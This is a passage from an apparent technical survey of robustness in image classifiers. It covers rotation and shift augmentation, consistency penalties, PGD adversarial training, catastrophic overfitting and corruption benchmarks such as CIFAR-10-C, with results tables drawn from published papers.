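- Standard training, which for both data sets already includes random cropping and so some small shifts.
- Random augmentation, which applies one random rotation and shift each time training uses a picture.
- Worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random combinations, runs the network on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward runs and one backward pass where standard training takes one of each, so it makes training about six times as long.

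| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, random change | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, random change | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation made the network about as accurate on randomly altered pictures as on unaltered ones, but 41% of test pictures still had at least one combination of alterations that the network got wrong. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 21 points and left clean accuracy unchanged, so training on rotated pictures cannot by itself explain the drop in clean accuracy.

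Cropping doesn't explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas so that rotating and shifting it cut nothing off. Standard networks still had grid accuracies of 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Testing each kind of change separately can miss many failures. On MNIST, a standard network misclassified 10% of test digits under some shift and 29% under some rotation, but 74% under some combination of the two. At least 35% of the digits were therefore misclassified only when shifted and rotated together.

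### Scattered failures

Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network misclassifies a picture often form several separate ranges, with correct answers in between, so there is often no single limit beyond which it starts to fail. Most pictures were misclassified at only a small share of the 775 combinations, but a significant minority were misclassified at 20% or more.

Gradient-based search works well for small pixel changes but does poorly for rotations and shifts. It starts from a random angle and shift, then repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction increases the network's loss. The loss has many low peaks across the range of angles and shifts, and the search tends to stop at a nearby one. On MNIST, it more often gets stuck where the loss is flat. Because it can adjust only the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, it has few ways around these peaks and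 flat regions. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random combinations of angle and shift lowered it to 20.1%.

Random training draws can also miss narrow failures. Suppose a network misreads a training picture at exactly one of the 775 combinations, and that random augmentation draws one combination per epoch, or pass through the training pictures. The chance of drawing the failing combination at least once in 100 epochs is

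$$1-\Big(\frac{774}{775}\Big)^{100}\approx 12\%.$$

A 95% chance of drawing the failing combination would take about 2,300 epochs. Worst-of-10 training makes 1,000 draws in 100 epochs, which raises the chance to 73%. If the failing combination is among the ten draws, it will usually have the highest loss, so the network will train on it. Failures that cover many combinations are much easier to find. If a picture fails at a fifth of the combinations, 20 random draws have a 99% chance of including a failure.

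In practice, the angles and shifts drawn can fall between grid points, so each combination in this example stands for a small range of both. The example also covers only training pictures, and a network that has corrected every failure on those can still fail on new ones.

Showing a network every combination once would be feasible. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, it takes 39 million copies, less than eight times the 5 million that 100 epochs of random augmentation use. But the combinations that cause errors change as the network learns, so a defender who wants to train on the worst combination each time has to search the grid again at every step, which would make training hundreds of times longer.

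Engstrom and colleagues got their best results by combining worst-of-10 training with a vote over several random rotations and shifts of each test picture. Grid accuracy rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Like randomised smoothing, the vote changes how the model makes predictions, so only part of this gain comes from the training data.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

Ordinary augmentation trains the network to give an altered copy the right label. A consistency penalty also trains it to give the copy and the original the same scores for every label, including the wrong ones. Let $x'$ be a rotated and shifted copy of $x$, let $f$ now stand for the network's scores, and let $\ell$ be the usual loss. Training then minimises

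$$\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,h\big(f(x),f(x')\big),$$

where $h$ measures how much the two sets of scores differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested this against networks with rotation built into their architecture. They used the same 775 combinations and found that a finer grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly. Their data sets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. The specialised network in the table has built-in rules for quarter turns, mirror images and shifts.

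| Network and training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary, random augmentation | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary, random augmentation and penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary, worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary, worst-of-10 and penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
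| Specialised, standard | 93.4% | 16.9% | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| Specialised, random augmentation | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

An ordinary network trained with one random copy and the penalty did slightly better on the grid than one with worst-of-10 training and no penalty, and it needed only a fraction of the computation. More search added little once the penalty was in place. Going from the worst of 10 to the worst of 20 raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by less than one percentage point in most comparisons and took about three times as long.

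The specialised network did badly without augmentation because its built-in rules cover turns of 90 degrees but not angles such as 17 degrees. With random augmentation it did much better than an ordinary network trained the same way, but an ordinary network trained with the penalty did even better. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its grid accuracy on the test pictures, which slightly favours the penalty, but a wide range of values worked, so this probably made little difference. They left open whether adding the penalty to a specialised network would do better still.

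Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to such changes need not reduce clean accuracy. They assume unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and a label that stays the same for all allowed versions of a picture. Under these assumptions, a network that performs best in the worst case also performs best on unaltered pictures. The SVHN results are consistent with this, since clean accuracy rose with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about two points compared with standard training, which is possible under the theorem because the data set is finite.

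Altered copies can also disrupt training if they are introduced too early. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) studies point clouds, which are sets of points that record three-dimensional shapes. One network's clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 75.3% when training used altered copies and a consistency penalty from the start. Using the copies without the penalty led to a similar drop, so the copies caused the problem. Phasing them in over the first ten epochs solved it for this network, but across eight architectures, phasing in helped five and hurt three.

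### Brightness and other natural conditions

Adding the same amount to every pixel imitates real lighting poorly, because real lighting also casts shadows and washes out bright surfaces. No simple formula turns a photograph taken at dusk into one taken at noon, so Robey and colleagues learn the change from data. They collect two sets of unlabelled pictures, one dark and one bright, which need not show the same objects. An image-to-image network learns to turn the dark pictures into plausible bright ones while keeping their content. Its output also depends on eight adjustable numbers, so it can produce many bright versions of the same dark picture.

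They then train a classifier on labelled dark pictures and generated bright copies of them, and test it on real bright pictures. On SVHN, accuracy on bright pictures rose from 30.5% without the copies to 69.5% with randomly chosen ones. Keeping the worst of several copies raised it only slightly further, to 70.9%. Worst-of-10 training helped much more with rotation, but that test used the worst of 775 versions of each picture, while this one used a single version. On German traffic signs, random copies raised accuracy from 40.3% to 48.3%, and a gradient search over the eight numbers raised it to 64.8%.

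A learned change can work on object classes that were not used to learn it. On ImageNet, Robey and colleagues learned a brightness change from ten classes and used it to train a classifier for 50 others. Accuracy on artificially brightened test pictures rose from 26.9% to 53.0%. They also report 0.56% accuracy for AugMix, an established augmentation method. Random guessing among 50 classes would get 2%, so something probably went wrong in that run, and the result is weak evidence about AugMix.

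To handle two conditions at once, they learned a separate change for each and applied one after the other. On ImageNet pictures with raised brightness and lowered contrast, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9%, although the only training pictures with both changes were generated copies. For brightness with fog, the gain was smaller, from 50.3% to 58.8%. Training used three random copies of each picture at a time rather than a grid of combinations.

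The method needs fewer labels, but someone still has to know which condition will matter and find pictures of it. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers this work under "distribution shifts", apart from the chapters on small perturbations. The distinction matters when judging the results, because a classifier with good accuracy on typical bright pictures may still fail at a particular brightness.

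Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, searched for failures of this kind in an automatic braking system. They generated road scenes that varied in the distance to another car, its sideways position and the brightness of the image, and tested an image classifier at points spread evenly through these ranges. Some of its mistakes were harmless because the missed car was too far away to hit, but others involved a nearby car and could have caused a collision. A defender with a limited budget can therefore concentrate on the dangerous part of the ranges.

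Training on such failures had mixed results. In a driving simulator, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network on 800 road pictures to recognise cows and trigger the brakes. They found positions, orientations and colours of the obstacle at which the car hit it, then retrained the network with pictures it had misclassified. The retrained network was about 92% accurate on validation pictures, but the car still hit the obstacle when it was placed in a difficult position. The impact was slower because the network detected the obstacle earlier. The data set was too small to show how well the approach would work at scale.

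### When the change alters the label

All these methods keep the original label on the altered copy, which is a mistake if the change alters what the picture shows. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. If a defender allowed all rotations, the training set would contain nearly identical pictures labelled "6" and "9". No classifier could get both right, and more copies would add more contradictions.

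Letters have the same problem, since an upside-down "u" reads as "n" and an upside-down "d" reads as "p". *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes a test in which vision-language models see text and must predict what it would read after a half turn. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B, were right about 2% of the time at best. Both scored zero when given the rule for rotating each letter and reversing the order.

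Changing a picture's brightness too much can erase what its label describes. If a photograph of a panda is darkened until every pixel is black, training a network to label it "panda" teaches the network to guess. Too much light can also erase part of a picture, such as small plants in direct sun. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to alter pictures so that a plant detector fails, with a penalty for alterations that destroy the picture's structure. This raised the detector's average precision from 90.7% to 91.6%.

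The safe range for a change depends on how people perceive the result. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly people label rotated pictures and allowing only the angles at which their reaction time stays about the same. De Silva and colleagues apply a similar standard to test pictures, and add that a change can be too weak to reveal anything.

### Failures in recent models

Recent image networks still fail under small shifts and rotations. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. When an adversary could shift the image by up to six pixels in each direction, a very small transformer lost 25% of its accuracy and a larger one lost 14%. A version whose architecture was redesigned to resist shifts lost 2% or less.

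Resistance to one kind of change doesn't carry over to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) presents networks redesigned to cope with shifts. All of them, like the unmodified networks, lost accuracy steadily as rotation increased from 0 to 20 degrees.

Very large collections of web pictures include many lighting and weather conditions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, and gives training on such collections as the likely reason. But this coverage has gaps. De Silva and colleagues tested Amazon Titan and OpenCLIP, two models used to search for similar pictures, by altering the search picture. Simulated weather was among the changes that most often made the models return a picture of the wrong category. They tested each change at only one strength, so the ranking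 could differ for milder or stronger versions.

Rotating a picture can make a model fail, and extra training can help. The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-3, an open model from Google, described rotated pictures inconsistently. Further training on rotated pictures fully corrected these failures by the thesis's own measure, which was qualitative labels for whether each description stayed stable.

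*RotBench* (Niu, Cho et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell how far a photograph has been turned. GPT-4o correctly identified the rotation of 93% of upside-down photographs but only 19% of those turned 270 degrees anticlockwise, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the leading models of summer 2025, also couldn't reliably tell 90 degrees from 270, while people were right more than 97% of the time. A model could fail this test and still recognise everything in a rotated picture, and a network that gave identical answers at every angle would have to fail it. Extra training helped models identify upside-down pictures, but each gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270.

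## Adversarial training: searching for failures instead of sampling them

Adversarial training uses the slopes of the model's loss to find the change to a picture that would raise the loss most, then trains on the changed picture. Random noise and random rotations alter pictures without regard to what the model currently gets wrong. Worst-of-k training does test the model, but only on changes drawn at random.

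### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss, it is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

For each picture, the inner part finds the allowed version $x'$ with the highest loss. The outer part looks for weights that minimise the average of these worst losses. Noise training instead minimises the average loss over random versions, which can be low even if a few versions have a very high loss. If the worst loss for a picture is low enough, no attack within the perturbation set can fool the model on that picture.

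Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For small pixel changes, training on one picture goes as follows:

1. Add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel value.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards to find out, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
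3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture, with the original label.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),y\big)\Big),$$

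where $\Pi_{B(x)}$ is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$, on the scale from 0 to 255. Take a pixel value of 100, and suppose the random start moves it to 105. If the first two steps both go upwards, it moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

Step 6 treats the altered picture as fixed, although a different picture may be the worst one for the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the altered picture is exactly the worst one. The adjustment that lowers the loss on that picture then also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't exactly meet either condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

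They also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. For each picture, the runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but with very similar losses. One run is therefore nearly as good as many. A perturbation with a much higher loss could still exist where gradient searches rarely reach.

### One step or several

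Early adversarial training altered each picture in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, as in the panda example, and named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They trained on a loss that gave equal weight to the original and the altered picture. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

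If the loss is linear throughout the perturbation set, its slopes are the same everywhere and a single step finds the worst change exactly. In a real network the slopes vary, and several small steps can follow them. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large $\varepsilon$, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against a seven-step attack, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by a 20-step attack.

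Training against PGD, the stronger search, also takes a larger network. Small networks trained against it gave every picture the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered pictures well.

### Ten gradient steps against random draws

We can use Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument to estimate how many random draws a gradient step replaces. Suppose the loss is linear near a picture with $n$ pixel values, and its slope with respect to each value is either $m$ or $-m$. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss raises it by $\varepsilon m n$ in total. If each value instead moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the total change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$.

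The worst change is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the average, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Random draws will never produce it, but they don't have to, since a smaller rise in the loss may be enough to cause an error. The number of draws depends on how much smaller:

| Share of the maximum rise that causes an error | Random draws for a 95% chance of one error |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 20 |
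| 5% | about 1,000 |
| 10% | about 200 million |
| 20% | more than $10^{28}$ |

Ten gradient steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, while checking a random draw takes one forward pass. The two methods therefore need about the same computation in the first row, but in the third, random sampling needs about 10 million times as much computation as the search. A single gradient step would be enough in this linear case. If some slopes are larger than others, random draws do somewhat better than in the table, and a curved loss can help either method.

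In the linear CIFAR-sized example from the first section, the nearest error was 0.23 away. Random changes of 8/255 per pixel move a picture only about 0.03 in that direction, so finding an error this way would take tens of trillions of draws.

Searching loses its advantage over random sampling when a change has only a few adjustable parameters. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) found that about 2.2% of the digits in InfiMNIST, a collection of slightly deformed MNIST digits, were adversarial examples. At that rate, about 140 random draws give a 95% chance of finding one. As the previous section described, ten random draws of rotations and shifts did far more damage than 200 gradient steps.

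### A training distribution that follows the model

Random noise and semantic augmentation draw altered copies of a picture from a distribution fixed before training begins. In adversarial training, the copies depend on the network's current weights, so the same picture yields different copies for different networks and at different stages of training. These copies are mostly inputs that random noise would almost never produce.

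Adversarial examples can therefore go out of date, so a defender can't simply make a large set once and store it. Goodfellow and colleagues' original network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made against it, but only 40.9% of those made against the adversarially trained network.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as searching noisy inputs for the hard ones. Most random noise barely affects the loss, and some makes the picture easier to classify. They tested this by training two networks on random noise, each with a maximum of $\varepsilon=0.25$ per pixel. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, so the noise had hardly helped.

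### What the search saves

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured how long different kinds of adversarial training took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Multiplying their numbers of epochs by the 50,000 training pictures gives the altered copies:

| Method | Epochs | Altered copies | Gradient computations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
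| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 500,000 | 4 million | 17.5 |
| "Free" training | 80 | 4 million | 4 million | 17.4 |
| One step from a random start | 15 | 750,000 | 1.5 million | 6.3 |

Seven-step PGD needs seven gradient computations for the search and one for the weight update, so each epoch takes about eight times as long as in ordinary training. "Free" training uses one backward pass both to alter the pictures and to update the weights, and repeats this eight times on each batch. The single-step method needs two gradient computations per picture.

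The first and last methods needed only 10 to 15 altered copies of each picture, whereas the networks in the section on random noise used 200. Much of the time adversarial training used to take had little to do with the search. On the same hardware, Mądry and colleagues' original code took 83 hours. Wong and colleagues saved most of that time with a different network, a better schedule for the size of the weight updates, and lower-precision arithmetic.

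However, the search doesn't reduce the number of original pictures needed. All three methods used the same 50,000 pictures, and even the most misleading altered copies add no new originals. Robust accuracy is usually much higher on training pictures than on test pictures, and a better search does not close that gap.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to zero within a short stretch of training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a case on CIFAR-10 at around epoch 23, where accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0% while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

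The collapse can happen because training checks only one point around each picture, where the single step lands. The network can lower its training loss by making that point easy to classify while leaving errors elsewhere in the perturbation set. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a collapsed network with single steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, a much smaller change in the same direction.

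Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss bends by comparing its slopes at a picture with its slopes at a random point nearby. Their measure is 1 if the slopes point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch of the collapse. The same thing happened in a network with a single layer and four filters, so depth isn't the cause. One filter in that network had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the measure from 0.08 to 0.71.

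After a collapse, the single step does almost no harm, so the network in effect trains on clean pictures. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early sign of collapse is that the step lowers the loss on a few pictures instead of raising it. Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

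A random start makes collapse less likely, but researchers disagree about why. Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives the network a greater variety of altered copies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD and then moving every pixel value to its upper or lower limit, which removes the variety inside the perturbation set. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the loss is closer to linear over short distances. Single-step training reached 45.4% with slightly shorter steps and no randomness, and 45.6% with a random start.

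A random start also has limits. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it prevented collapse up to $\varepsilon=9/255$, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse, from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

### Cheaper training in 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods try to keep the low cost of a single step without the risk of collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over twenty methods with the same network and settings. Each run on CIFAR-10 lasted 100 epochs on 49,000 pictures, or about 4.9 million altered copies. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks:

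| Training on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original picture | 37.3% | 33 |
| One step from a random start | 43.1% | 32 |
| FGSM-RS-CS (random start with smoother convergence) | 48.6% | 30 |
| GradAlign (one step with a penalty for bending) | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET (one step with label information removed) | 50.0% | 43 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 116 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 |

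LIET came within half a percentage point of the best multi-step result in just over a third of the time. The last row is the fair comparison because the single-step methods also averaged the network's weights over the course of training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET reached 19.9% in 3.2 hours, compared with 19.8% in 7.9 hours for multi-step PGD with averaged weights.

The benchmark probably makes collapse look less serious than it is. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that was most robust on a small validation set, so a run that collapses late can still score well. They also helped design LIET.

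*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) measured a collapse in robustness every 25 batches and found that it took only about 75 batches. In a second set of measurements, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The network lost about three quarters of its robustness, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. The loss therefore put almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

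Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on the validation set falls more than 8 points below its best. It also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered pictures, because the average drifts too in plain single-step training. The method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 in 63 minutes. None of its four runs collapsed, compared with two of four without the resets. This is weak evidence that the method prevents collapse, since the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

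Methods that work on CIFAR-10 may collapse on other images. Teymourian and colleagues compared single-step methods on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, without retuning them. Two established methods, N-FGSM and AAER, kept only 1.9% robust accuracy, while SORA kept 35.5%. AAER, the method from the 2025 thesis, penalises steps that lower the loss, and it prevented collapse in the thesis's experiments.

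SORA adjusts its step length to how sharply the loss curves, using gradients that training has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Removing this adjustment cut accuracy under a ten-step attack from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation in step length cut it by only 0.2 points. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the length of a step matters more than its randomness.

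### When gradients mislead the search

Adversarial training works only if the search comes close to the worst change, and a gradient search needs useful gradients to do that. For example, if a network rounds every pixel value before processing it, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradients are zero and PGD misses errors that are still there.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. It describes three types of misleading gradient and an attack for each.

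In adversarial training, misleading gradients fill the training set with harmless copies and make robust accuracy look high under a weak test. After the collapse that Pan studied, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% even though the network failed against a ten-step attack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, SSAT kept 51.5% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

Goodfellow and colleagues' results may be an early sign of the same problem. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples made against it and 19.6% of those made against the original network, even though an attack that uses the network's own slopes should normally be stronger.

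Researchers often check for warning signs like this one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five usual signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass all the checks and still rely on misleading gradients.

### Attacks outside the perturbation set

Even with a perfect search, adversarial training protects only against changes that belong to the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with $\varepsilon=0.3$. It classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack of that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the perturbations were slightly larger.

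The drop is probably so sharp because digit networks can learn to round each pixel to black or white (see the section on random noise). With $\varepsilon=0.3$, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so rounding at any threshold between these values recovers the original color. Training doesn't push the threshold further from 0.3 or 0.7, so a slightly larger change can cross it.

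Training on small pixel changes also does not guarantee robustness to other changes, such as rotation. Enlarging the perturbation set covers more attacks, but only works if the perturbations do not change the correct label.

### Changes that alter the true class

Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. This erases the picture's content as completely as extreme darkening does. Smaller changes can be worse for training, because they can turn one digit into another while the training label stays the same.

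Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program took training digits of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the closest match as a guide for the change. The researchers also made changes by hand. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit:

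| Largest change per pixel | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The first row uses the same $\varepsilon$ as Mądry and colleagues' network. If a perturbation in the allowed set turns a 3 into a 5, the min-max objective still keeps the label "3". Training then makes the network ignore the strokes that distinguish the two digits, and a more successful search makes this worse.

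Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that provably kept the correct original label for 87% of test digits under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. But it agreed with the human labels on only 60% of the digits changed by a program and 12% of those changed by hand. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on such inputs than undefended networks.

The problem is less visible for photographs because current networks resist only very small changes to them. It would appear with a larger perturbation set, since pixel distance doesn't reliably indicate whether two pictures show the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, and random noise that changed the photograph by the same pixel distance left the bird recognisable. They prove that constructing a distance that always ranks pictures of the same class as closer than pictures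 of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

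## Which failures each defence reaches and which it makes worse

Photographs can come out blurred, foggy, tilted or dark without any attacker, and a defence against one of these problems can make another worse. Researchers test for these side effects with corruption benchmarks, which are sets of pictures altered in common ways. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test pictures altered by 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. ImageNet-C is the equivalent for ImageNet.

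The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each defence gains or loses on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training. Two columns cover attacks on pixels, one with a limit on the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm) and the other with a limit on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures (the L2 norm).

The results for noise, blur, fog, contrast and brightness come from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). Those for rotation and shift come from Engstrom and colleagues, who used the worst of 775 combinations of the two. The attack figures for adversarial training come from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), and those for semantic augmentation come from *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and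 Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025). The entries in words come from Ford and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack (L∞) | Attack (L2) | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | Rotation and shift | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | some gain | some gain | +25 | +5 | −18 | −25 | no data | −2 |
| Semantic augmentation | −1 | +1 | +18 | +11 | +5 | +13 | +56 | +1 |
| Adversarial training | +71 | larger gain | +14 | +7 | −17 | −5 | +3 | −8 |

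The adversarial training here used L∞ changes, and the 71-point gain is for a limit of 4/255, half the usual limit. The row for semantic augmentation combines three methods. Random rotations and shifts produced the 56-point gain, and RandAugment, which picks changes at random from a list, produced the attack figures. The other figures come from AutoAugment, a mixture of changes that a search program chose to raise clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those.

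### Gains on noise and blur, losses on fog and contrast

Average scores hide most of these differences. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network averaged 76.3%, an adversarially trained one 80.9% and a noise-trained one 81.2%. The noise-trained network scored about ten points higher than the adversarially trained one on noisy pictures, but lower on all five kinds of blur. The ordinary network beat both on defocus and motion blur.

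Both defences did badly on fog and low contrast, and the damage grew with the strength of the corruption:

| Training | Mildest contrast change | Severest contrast change | Mildest fog | Severest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 85.7% | 94.9% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 86.7% | 55.3% | 86.8% | 44.2% |
| Random noise | 90.5% | 19.4% | 91.5% | 38.0% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the noise-trained network had lost most of its ability to classify very low-contrast pictures.

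The size of the loss also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. Ford and colleagues' ordinary network classified 92.2% of low-contrast pictures correctly, averaged over all five strengths, while Yin and colleagues' ordinary network, which had the same architecture, classified 82.3% correctly. The adversarially trained network scored 77.0% in both papers, so its loss on contrast is 15 points against Ford's network and 5 against Yin's. The loss on fog is about 17 points in both comparisons.

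Whether a defence helps or hurts overall can even depend on the scoring method. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 77% to 81%, but worsened the benchmark's usual score, mean corruption error, from an ordinary network's 100 to 108. This score divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of an ordinary network and averages the ratios as percentages. It worsened because the ratios give a lot of weight to corruptions that are easy for an ordinary network. On brightened pictures, for instance, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%.

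Noise training can lose most of its benefit, even on noisy pictures, if the noise changes slightly. On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network classified 67.5% of noisy pictures correctly, against 40.3% for an ordinary network. The public version of ImageNet-C stores such pictures as JPEG files, and the compression alters the noise almost invisibly. On those files the noise-trained network scored 40.3% and the ordinary one 36.6%, so the gain shrank from 27 points to less than 4.

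Measuring accuracy on noisy images is still a useful, quick check on other defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### The frequency explanation

A picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture and form its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next and form its fine detail. Natural pictures are strongest in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so compared with a photograph it is mostly fine detail. Blur removes fine detail, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect the broad patterns.

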